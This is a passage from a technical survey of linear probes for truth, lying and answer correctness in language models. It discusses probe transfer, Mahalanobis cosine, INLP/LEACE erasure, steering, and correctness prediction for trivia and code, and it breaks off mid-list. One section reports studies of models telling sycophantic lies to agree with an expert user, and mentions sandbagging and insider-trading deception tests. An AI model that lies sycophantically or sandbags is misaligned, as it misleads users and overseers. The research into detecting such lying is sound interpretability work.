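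| Logistic regression, trained on the 14 other tasks | 69.2% |
| Difference of means, trained on the 14 other tasks | 70.5% |
| Logistic regression, trained on all 17 tasks | 79.1% |

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this from the two-domain example, since identifying the general half of the probe requires data from another domain, however much we have from A.

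Liu and colleagues trained their probes on the joined outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, from several layers. Probes on the residual stream did at least three percentage points worse, so the result is more complicated than a single direction in the residual stream. The training tasks also included long-answer versions of two test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but this overlap doesn't explain the result, since the difference-of-means probe averages 72% on the other six datasets.

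In Mistral-7B, the same kind of probe reached 77.1%, far above the 59.1% from asking the model. In Llama-2-13B-chat, it reached 73.9%, but asking the model gave 72.7%, so the probe added little. The experiment is good evidence that some of the signal is shared across tasks. But 70% accuracy is far from reliable, and the rise to 79% when the test tasks are added to the training data suggests that much of the signal is not shared.

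### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In 2026 Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed that both sides of the dispute over a general truth direction are partly right. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a model has truth directions at many levels of generality, from those that work in every domain to those that work in only one, and a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them.

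They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on an action, "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" | The opposite verdict |

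Two more datasets are about lying. For the one on sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B exam questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who states an answer. They counted a case as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. Each lie has a control with the same question and biography, in which the user states the model's original answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from controls by detecting agreement.

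For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so they labeled false statements as honest and true ones as lies. They also used existing tests of deception, including insider trading and sandbagging.

The probes were logistic regressions fitted to layer 33 activations, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another (for example, 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements), but scored about 0.55, close to chance, on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which is below chance. But a probe trained on all the domains did about as well in each as the best single-domain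 probe.

The word "not" may partly explain the good transfer among the five kinds. Ying and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write true claims and then make them false, sometimes by adding "not". In four of the five datasets, claims containing "not" are therefore more likely to be false. This can't explain all the transfer, because many false claims change a number or a name instead. Poulis and colleagues add that the tasks were of similar difficulty, so the good transfer doesn't conflict with the failures they found on counting and arithmetic.

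The near-chance score on sycophantic lies is also ambiguous. Reading a professor's answer might change which answer the model represents as true, and a good truth probe would then rate the new answer as true. Ying and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only cases where the model was confident in its first answer or, alternatively, only cases where that answer was correct. The results were similar. Neither filter shows what the model represented after reading the professor's answer.

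### Why ordinary cosine misses shared structure

Most of the probes have low ordinary cosine similarity to each other, though probes that share a direction might be expected to point roughly the same way. Even the definitional and empirical probes, which transfer almost perfectly, have a cosine near zero.

Ordinary cosine counts all dimensions equally, but the activations in these datasets vary mainly along fewer than 200 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. Differences between two probes along the other dimensions lower their cosine while hardly changing how they score any item. Ying and colleagues therefore used a covariance-weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine:

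$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. Take two dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes, (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1). The two versions give

$$\cos = \frac{0.09 - 1}{0.09 + 1} \approx -0.83 \qquad \cos_\Sigma = \frac{100 \times 0.09 - 1}{100 \times 0.09 + 1} = 0.8$$

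The probes look almost opposite, yet they rank most items similarly, because items differ mainly along the first dimension.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The test domain's own probe sorts those data almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also sort them well. The weighted cosine also can't be used to predict transfer to a domain without labels, because calculating it requires a probe trained on that domain.

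Directions can have low cosines and still share a great deal, which weakens one argument against a general direction. Armstrong and colleagues compared answer-correctness directions from three question sets in five models and found no ordinary cosine above 0.31. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found mostly low cosines between probes for seven question sets, and a correlation of 0.59 between cosine and transfer. They also found that these probes transferred poorly, a result that doesn't depend on how similarity between directions is measured.

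### What a joint fit can't show

Ying and colleagues take the pooled probe's success as evidence that general directions exist and that single-domain probes had failed to find them. But a pooled probe can also succeed when the domains share no direction, as in the earlier example of ten perpendicular directions.

One direction can separate true from false statements in several unrelated domains even when the gap between them isn't very large. Suppose three domains each have a gap of 3 units along their own direction, the three directions are perpendicular, and the noise is 1 unit in every direction. A probe trained on one domain has an AUROC of 0.98 on that domain and 0.5 on the other two. Along the sum of the three directions, the gap in each domain is $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, and the AUROC is 0.89. If the original gaps were 6 units, the sum would score 0.99 in all three domains, so even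 an almost perfect joint fit doesn't require a shared feature.

Testing on a fourth domain left out of training would distinguish the two cases. If that domain also had its own perpendicular direction, the sum would score 0.5 there, whereas a shared feature would still work.

Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test, and their pooled probes stayed well above chance. Ying and colleagues instead tested their pooled probe with five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the examples at a time, but every domain still contributed to training. This rules out memorised examples, but the probe could still be combining separate directions. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their universal directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones". The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of sharing, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.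 For the two kinds of lying, the only evidence is the joint fit. An obvious next step would be to train on everything except the sycophantic lies and then test on them.

Because of how the sets are labelled, the pooled probe has to rank true statements above false ones in the five ordinary sets and false statements above true ones in the expectation-inverted set, so it can't be measuring literal truth. It could be measuring something like honesty towards the user, or adding together several directions, including a separate one for the dishonest character. Von Klinski and colleagues labelled similar cases by factual truth, so a "general truth direction" found in their data would differ from one found in this pooled set.

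Azizian and colleagues did test probes on domains left out of training, and the results were less encouraging. They labelled answers that Qwen 2.5 7B had generated itself, on seven question sets covering trivia, biology, reading and mathematics. Probes trained on six sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They then tried to build the seventh probe as a weighted combination of the other six, using labels from the seventh set to choose the weights. This combination also did worse than the seventh set's own probe, so the other six probes had not captured all of its signal.

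Training on all seven sets at once also worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes, as it would if the directions were perpendicular. But adding up seven copies of the same probe would also reproduce the joint probe, so this result alone is little evidence that the directions differ. The drop in performance on left-out sets is much stronger evidence.

The two held-out tests may not conflict. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets rather than six, and found that the variety helped. Their models also read supplied answers, including wrong ones invented by GPT-4, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. Both tests showed a gap between probes trained on the target domain and probes that were not. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar result for deception. The system prompt that produced the best probe differed across datasets, which favours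 specialised detectors.

### Removing directions to see what is left

Ying and colleagues also looked for general and specific directions by erasing some of them, with two methods, and retraining probes on what remained.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, removes that classifier's direction from every activation, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does better than guessing. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 35 rounds of removing gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still predict gender with 85% accuracy, so INLP had removed only the gender information that a linear classifier could use.

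INLP can find more directions for correctness than the model has features for it. In the toy example used earlier to compare probes, the right answers were (3, 0) and (5, 2), the wrong ones were (0, 0) and (2, 2), and logistic regression gave the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves the diagonal (1, 1), on which the right answers score 3 and 7 and the wrong ones 0 and 4, so the AUROC is still 0.75. INLP would therefore find a second direction for correctness, although the data contain only one such feature.

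Ying and colleagues adapted the method into what they call Stratified INLP:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction and repeat. This gives a handful of general directions.
2. Do the same for groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove what only some of them share.
3. Run INLP on each domain separately, using what remains. This gives four specific directions per domain.

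The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. Most of the specific directions worked well in their own domain and were near chance in the others.

The general directions come from joint training, so they share its weakness as evidence. The specific directions may reflect artefacts of individual datasets, since an artefact would also predict the labels in one dataset and nowhere else. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated statements may contain spurious features.

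Their other method, LEACE, does the erasure in one step. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening), then removes the direction that separates the class means, then undoes the rescaling. With two classes, the three steps combine into

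$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\; \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. In the toy example $\delta$ is (3, 0). The formula moves each right answer 1.5 units to the left and each wrong answer 1.5 units to the right. Both short answers land on (1.5, 0) and both long ones on (3.5, 2), so correctness has vanished and length is intact.

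Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Performance on the erased kind dropped to chance, as the method guarantees. Probes for the other kinds still sorted their own domain perfectly and transferred to some other domains. The domains where transfer failed depended on which kind had been erased.

The perfect scores within each domain don't show much, because each erasure removes a single direction, and true and false statements in another domain stay apart unless their difference points in exactly that direction. The uneven loss of transfer is more informative. If transfer depended on one shared direction, erasing it should weaken transfer among the remaining domains by similar amounts. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, and it gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, and less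 to those shared by all domains or specific to one. This fits a set of partly shared directions better than a single truth feature, at least for the linear part of the signal.

### Steering with general and specific directions

To test causal use, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, which played no part in fitting the directions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

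$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

before and after adding a direction at layer 15. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one in the first case and about 7% less likely in the second. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Steering mostly changed how confident the model was and rarely which answer it preferred.

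The effective specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, especially the wrong one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with variation from the sycophancy data, which has little to do with SimpleQA. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation.

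So this pooled direction is a poor tool for making answers more accurate. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether models use a general truth feature, because the effects are tiny and Ying and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same size. They also found their directions with logistic regression, which gave weaker steering than difference of means in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. Steering with a pooled difference-of-means direction, fitted without the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets, would be a fairer test.

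### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models to see whether post-training had separated sycophantic lying from other falsehoods. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth, then tested the probes on sycophantic lies.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

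The probe directions for truth and for sycophantic lying were also more similar in the base models than in the chat models. Ying and colleagues propose that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The two changes occur together, but the comparison does not show that one causes the other. The researchers did not test whether reversing the shift in representations would make a chat model less sycophantic.

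The size of the shift also depends on how researchers fit the probes. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only with stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.83 between factual error and sycophancy in a Gemma chat model, using difference-of-means probes restricted to a subspace shared by the two tasks. Scores near 0.6 in chat models may therefore be partly due to probes fitting the details of their training domain, as in the example of domains A and B.

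## Correctness of the model's own answers

The truth probes described so far classify text that a model reads, but someone using a model usually wants to know whether its own answer is right. Researchers can look for this information in the model's activations at the end of the question or at the end of the answer. At the end of the question, an activation can contain at most a forecast of success. That forecast may depend entirely on how hard the question is, in which case it cannot help in choosing between two answers to the same question. By the end of the answer, an activation can also contain an assessment of that particular answer.

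### Forecasting success from the question

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations recorded before a model answers can predict if the answer will be correct, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model questions from TriviaQA, recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, and then let the model answer. They fitted a difference-of-means direction to separate right from wrong answers and applied it unchanged to five other question sets.

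They compared it with two baselines. One is a classifier trained on the same trivia questions; its only input is a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. The other is the percentage confidence that the model states when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Questions | Direction from trivia | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
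|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Single arithmetic operations | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

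On trivia itself, the text classifier did better than the direction in five of the six models, so a good score there doesn't require access to the model's activations. The classifier had learned which trivia questions are hard, and this carried over poorly to the datasets in the other rows. The direction carried over much better, so it must reflect something about the model that the text summary lacks.

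The exception is GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions, but the trivia direction predicts success on single arithmetic operations very well, so mathematics alone can't explain the exception. GSM8K's word problems need several steps, and the example answers in the prompt gave only a number, with no working. Prompted this way, the models solved only 11–44% of the problems. When the prompt ends, a model may not yet have done the computation that determines whether it will succeed.

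A classifier based on a direction fitted to GSM8K was 65–67% accurate, compared with about 50% for one based on the trivia direction. This modest signal could be a prediction of success along a different direction from the trivia one, or it could just reflect which problems are longer and harder.

The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest score on trivia and was the only one above 0.70 on Olympic medals. Directions fitted to its other question sets also transferred between more pairs of sets than in the smaller models. Size may explain these results, but they come from only one model, and the 32-billion-parameter model did worse on medals than two of the 8-billion-parameter models.

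Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Questions that drew this reply scored even lower on the direction than questions the model tried and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction measures confidence. Their method partly produces this result, because they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the direction, but the extreme cases in Mistral 7B also support their suggestion. Among the birth years the model got right, Darwin's and Einstein's scored highest, and the British actor Jim Carter's was one of the lowest. A. A. Milne's also scored high, although the model's answer was off by ten years. The direction seems to track how familiar the subject is, which is a sensible basis for predicting recall but a poor one for predicting whether a multi-step calculation will be correct.

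### Hard problems and wrong programs

Code is convenient for this research because automatic tests can check it. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The model's first program passed the tests on 40% of them. A linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which programs would pass, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a classifier given only the prompt's length. Removing the linear effect of length from the activations lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.84.

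Length is a weak proxy for difficulty, though. The tasks were divided into easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not measure how well the tier alone predicts success. Suppose the tiers were equally large and the model solved 80% of the easy tasks, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones, which also makes 40% overall. The tier alone would then predict success with an AUROC of 0.85.

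Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured how much of a probe's score comes from problem difficulty. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs for each problem. Besides the usual AUROC, which pools programs from all problems, they computed a second AUROC using only pairs of programs for the same problem, where one passes the tests and the other fails.

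| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| End of the program | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

At the end of the prompt, the model has not written a program, so the probe cannot distinguish between programs for the same problem and scores close to chance at ranking them. In Qwen3-Coder, probing after the program is finished barely raises the pooled score. Nearly all of the 0.90 AUROC comes from identifying which problems the model tends to fail, rather than from detecting bad code. The activations of gpt-oss contain much more information about the individual program.

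That information transfers poorly between programming languages. Campos and colleagues trained probes on programs in one of three languages (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on another, using problems that were not in the training data. The same-problem score for gpt-oss fell from 0.78 to 0.62. They also compared five methods that read a separate pass in which the model judges the program. After a change of language, all five scored 0.58–0.64 on same-problem pairs in both models, while their pooled scores were still 0.67–0.81.

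They also moved probes between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, a set of more practical tasks that use software libraries. Qwen3-Coder's LiveCodeBench probe fell from 0.84 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, but a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.69 there, so most of the drop reflects a harder test. In the other direction, moving the probe did lower the score. The BigCodeBench probe scored 0.70 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.84 for the probe trained there. Asking the model whether the program was correct, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score, gave 0.65 on BigCodeBench and 0.82 on LiveCodeBench without any training.

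Restricting a probe to a few well-chosen dimensions sometimes helped, as it did for Yoo and Skapars. Campos and colleagues looked for six dimensions that control the model's verdict on a program by swapping them between examples and checking that the verdict changed. In predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right, a probe on these dimensions scored 0.73 after a change of language, compared with 0.67 for a probe on the full activation. The advantage didn't extend to gpt-oss or to predicting whether the program itself was correct.

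### Comparing answers to the same question

Armstrong and colleagues avoid the problem of question difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The answers come from multiple-choice tests, so the model reads them rather than writes them. For fifty questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test set, they placed each option after the question and recorded the activation at its last token. Their direction is the average difference between the activations for the right option and the wrong ones. To answer a new question, they choose the option whose activation has the highest projection onto this direction.

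The direction mentioned earlier that captures only the presence of an answer was about three to five times as consistent across questions, measured as the length of the average difference relative to its spread. But it picked fewer right options than the model's own probabilities did:

| Model | Most probable option | "An answer is present" | "The answer is right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
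| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

At one layer of the small Llama model, the two directions were almost the same, and choosing answers with either one gave the right option more than half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a peculiarity of that layer.

They then applied the direction from ARC to other tests without refitting it. The table shows the change, in percentage points, compared with choosing the most probable option.

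| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| Physics | +5.3 | −4.6 | −4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

A direction derived from science questions helped more with world history than with physics or chemistry, so subject matter doesn't explain where the direction works. The difference may be because physics and chemistry questions more often require calculation, while history questions mostly require recall.

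On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the direction from ARC did much worse than choosing the most probable option. Part of the loss comes from the method, since directions fitted to HellaSwag itself also did worse than this baseline in Gemma and Llama. The ARC direction scored 10 to 17 points lower than those directions. The baseline is also unusually strong on this test, because plausibility is what a language model's probabilities measure best.

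Using the direction to choose among a model's own answers did not improve accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues had a model answer each question in a set from TriviaQA five times, then picked the answer with the highest projection onto the direction. The picked answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to format, because the generated answers were often full sentences, unlike the short options in ARC. They did not test a direction fitted to answers in the same format. The weak same-problem scores for programs suggest another explanation, that a model's own mistakes are harder to tell from its correct answers than a test's wrong options are from the right ones.

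### Do low cosines mean separate subspaces?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models use "geometrically independent subspaces" for different kinds of correctness, based on the low cosines between their directions for ARC, biology questions and TruthfulQA. But ordinary cosines can understate how much two directions share, as the covariance-weighted version showed for truth probes.

The biology direction was fitted to only 10 to 30 examples. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B it gave no improvement on biology questions, whereas the ARC direction improved accuracy on the same questions by 20 points. This successful transfer is good evidence against separate subspaces. Since the biology direction doesn't work on its own subject, it is evidently a bad estimate, and errors in estimates push cosines towards zero. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.4 with the same true direction and their errors are unrelated,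 their cosine with each other will be only about 0.16. The near-zero cosine for biology is therefore poor evidence of separate subspaces.

TruthfulQA is a stronger case. Its direction also came from fifty examples, and it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 38 to 45 points in the three small models, compared with 5 to 13 for the ARC direction. The difference is clear, but it may come from how the answers are worded rather than from a different kind of correctness. Wrong answers in TruthfulQA typically assert a popular misconception, while right ones often deny it or decline to commit. A direction for cautious or negative wording could therefore pick out many right answers without using the question. Scoring the answers without the questions would test this, but Armstrong and colleagues report no such control.

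*The Confidence Manifold* reports that answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, so length does not explain the probe's performance. A probe also scored 0.93 on paraphrases it had not seen, so it did not depend on exact wording. But paraphrasing does not change whether an answer denies a claim, so neither check rules out that the probe detects an answer's style rather than its correctness.

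The transfer results in *The Confidence Manifold* fit the suspicion that TruthfulQA is unusual. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets, which cover science, common sense and fact-checking. Probes trained on three of the four sets and tested on the fourth scored 0.73–0.91 in five instruction-tuned models. This is good evidence of a shared signal, at least when models read supplied answers. Three older GPT-2 models reached only 0.50–0.56, but they are smaller and not instruction-tuned, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

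A fifth set, HaluEval, was an exception. The TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18–0.47 on it, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. A score that high suggests that HaluEval's right and wrong answers differ in some easily detected way besides correctness.

### How many dimensions, and do they matter?

*The Confidence Manifold* also estimates how many dimensions the correctness signal takes up. For 11 models, probes restricted to 2 to 8 dimensions worked best on TruthfulQA, and adding more made them worse. The signal could still be a single feature, because one dimension was within 0.07 of the best AUROC in every model, and extra dimensions can help a probe without containing any correctness signal themselves. In the toy example, the second axis only cancelled the effect of answer length.

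Adding the correctness direction while Qwen2-7B answered new TruthfulQA questions lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. The difference between adding and subtracting was 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one for random directions of the same size. An earlier version of the study, with nine models, reported 3 to 8 dimensions and a difference of 10.9 points. The direction evidently influences the answers modestly. Nobody tested whether it reduces errors on other question sets, so it may work here by making the model more inclined to deny things, which improves TruthfulQA scores.

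### When the probe and the model disagree

A probe sometimes favours the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a possible "routing problem", in which the model has the information but does not use it in its output. Some researchers have compared it to lying.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements between probe and output in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions and statements. It sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the output each were. If a model encoded the right answer but suppressed it, there should be cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. These were rare on two of the three sets.

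Often the probe was uncertain and the output was confidently wrong. The probe did better in some of these cases because its confidence better matched its accuracy, without detecting the correct answer. In other cases, the probe and the output did well on different questions. A weighted average of their predictions, with the weight chosen on separate examples, was more accurate than either alone in four of six comparisons. On science questions, for instance, GPT-J's output was 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%.

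Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements. The models' outputs on CREAK were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably have changed the result. The comparison also favours the probe, because it learns from labelled examples while the model gets only a prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three sets.

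*The Confidence Manifold* found a similar limit in newer models. On TruthfulQA, probes scored 0.80–0.94 across four models, while output-based measures scored 0.44–0.64. On the three ordinary sets, Qwen2-7B's own probability that an answer was true scored 0.93–0.95, about as well as reading its activations. If models routinely encoded correct answers without outputting them, reading the activations should work better on ordinary questions too.

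### The model's judgement and the facts

What does a correctness probe read when the model is wrong about its own answer? Right answers are usually also answers the model believes, so ordinary data can't tell. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which they differ. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times each. For each question with mixed results, Lu took one right and one wrong answer and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only pairs in which the model judged both answers with at least 70% confidence. This gives four groups:

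| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

The activations come from the end of the answer, before the model was asked for its judgement. Writing $\mu_A$ for the average activation in group A, and so on, Lu computed a direction for the model's judgement and one for actual correctness:

$$v_{\text{judgement}} = \frac{(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)}{2} \qquad v_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)}{2}$$

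Each term in the first expression compares accepted with rejected answers that are equally correct, and each term in the second compares right with wrong answers that the model judged alike. Their sum is $\mu_A - \mu_D$, the difference between right, accepted answers and wrong, rejected ones. A probe fitted only on answers where correctness and the model's judgement agree would learn this mixture.

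Comparing group B (right answers the model rejected) with group C (wrong answers it accepted) separates correctness from the model's judgement. A direction for correctness should score B higher, and a direction for judgement should score C higher. Lu computed a direction as the difference of means between right and wrong answers in one subject, mathematics or film facts, ignoring the model's judgements, and tested it in the other. It scored C higher in all eight comparisons. The judgement direction also transferred between the subjects in every model, but the correctness direction did not transfer, scoring below 0.5 in every case.

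This fits the earlier point that a probe can detect at most the model's own estimate of correctness. Lu's selection makes the effect look larger than it would be in everyday use, because B and C contain only confident misjudgements. But a correctness probe would be most valuable in these cases, and here the part that transfers matches the model's mistake.

### Where transfer stops

The probes of Azizian and colleagues transferred poorly overall but well among three sets of general-knowledge questions. The probes for two of these sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Probes for biology and for mathematics did not transfer to other subjects. When they forced each probe to use as few of the residual stream's numbers as possible, most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of the numbers they used. This low overlap is weaker evidence of separate signals than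 it seems, because such a probe will keep only one of several numbers that contain the same information, and which one it keeps can differ between datasets.

Orgad and colleagues had similarly concluded in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) that models have several notions of truthfulness. They based this on the finding, according to Armstrong and colleagues' summary, that probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual retrieval, but not between tasks that require different skills.

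Reasoning tasks partly share a direction related to correctness. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used 25 tasks in which models write out their reasoning. They copied single activations from this reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each activation by whether the resulting answer was correct. The label marks whether an activation contains enough to produce the correct answer, which is related to correctness but not the same.

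Probes for this label, trained on one task and tested on another, scored above chance on 587 of 600 task pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type, such as two logical tasks, and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer to and from arithmetic was weakest, at 0.55–0.63. Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a direction for each question from labelled activations for that question. Rotating the activation at the end of the prompt to align with this direction raised accuracy from 46% to 85%, but using the average of these directions across a task gave no gain. The improvement therefore depended on information specific to each question, which may largely be the answer itself.

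Correctness signals thus transfer best within factual recall. They transfer much less well between recall and multi-step reasoning, and a direction for factual correctness can be harmful when the task is to choose a plausible continuation. Familiarity would explain much of this pattern, since it predicts success on almost any recall question but is a poor predictor of whether the third step of a calculation is right. Lu's judgement direction is the main exception, because it transfers between film facts and mathematics. Lu compared right and wrong answers to the same question, whereas Azizian and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so their probes could also learn what makes questions hard in each subject. Some of the apparent separation between recall and mathematics may therefore come from differences in what makes their questions hard.

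## Confidence and the expected success of the current attempt

In Lu's experiment, the direction that transferred between film facts and mathematics tracked the model's own judgement of its answers, even where that judgement was wrong. A model could also make such a judgement earlier, while it is still working. Value, or expected future reward, makes this idea precise. For the state $s_t$ reached at step $t$, it is

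$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t \right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and a language model gets only one reward, at the end, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a half-finished attempt is then the probability that the model will reach the right answer. If 7 out of 10 continuations would succeed, the value is 0.7.

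The value of an attempt, meaning its expected success, depends on what the model will do next as well as on whether what it has written so far is true. Every line of a partial proof can be true even though the method will fail, and an attempt that contains a slip can still be promising if the model usually catches such slips. The same half-finished proof also has a higher value for a stronger model.

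Next-token probability is different again, because it concerns only the next piece of text. A model can be almost certain to write "therefore" in a proof that will fail. Even averaged over a whole answer, these probabilities can be nearly as high for wrong answers as for right ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the average probability per token was about 0.90 for right answers and 0.86 for wrong ones, and the five most probable wrong answers reached about 0.95.

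### A direction from a guessing game

Jiang and colleagues looked for a value direction in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They wanted text in which the prospects of an attempt change at a known point, so they used a game. A player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt scored +1 or −1. They built the direction in four steps:

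1. They collected 50 criteria, 15 about form, such as punctuation, and 35 about content, such as mentioning a gemstone.
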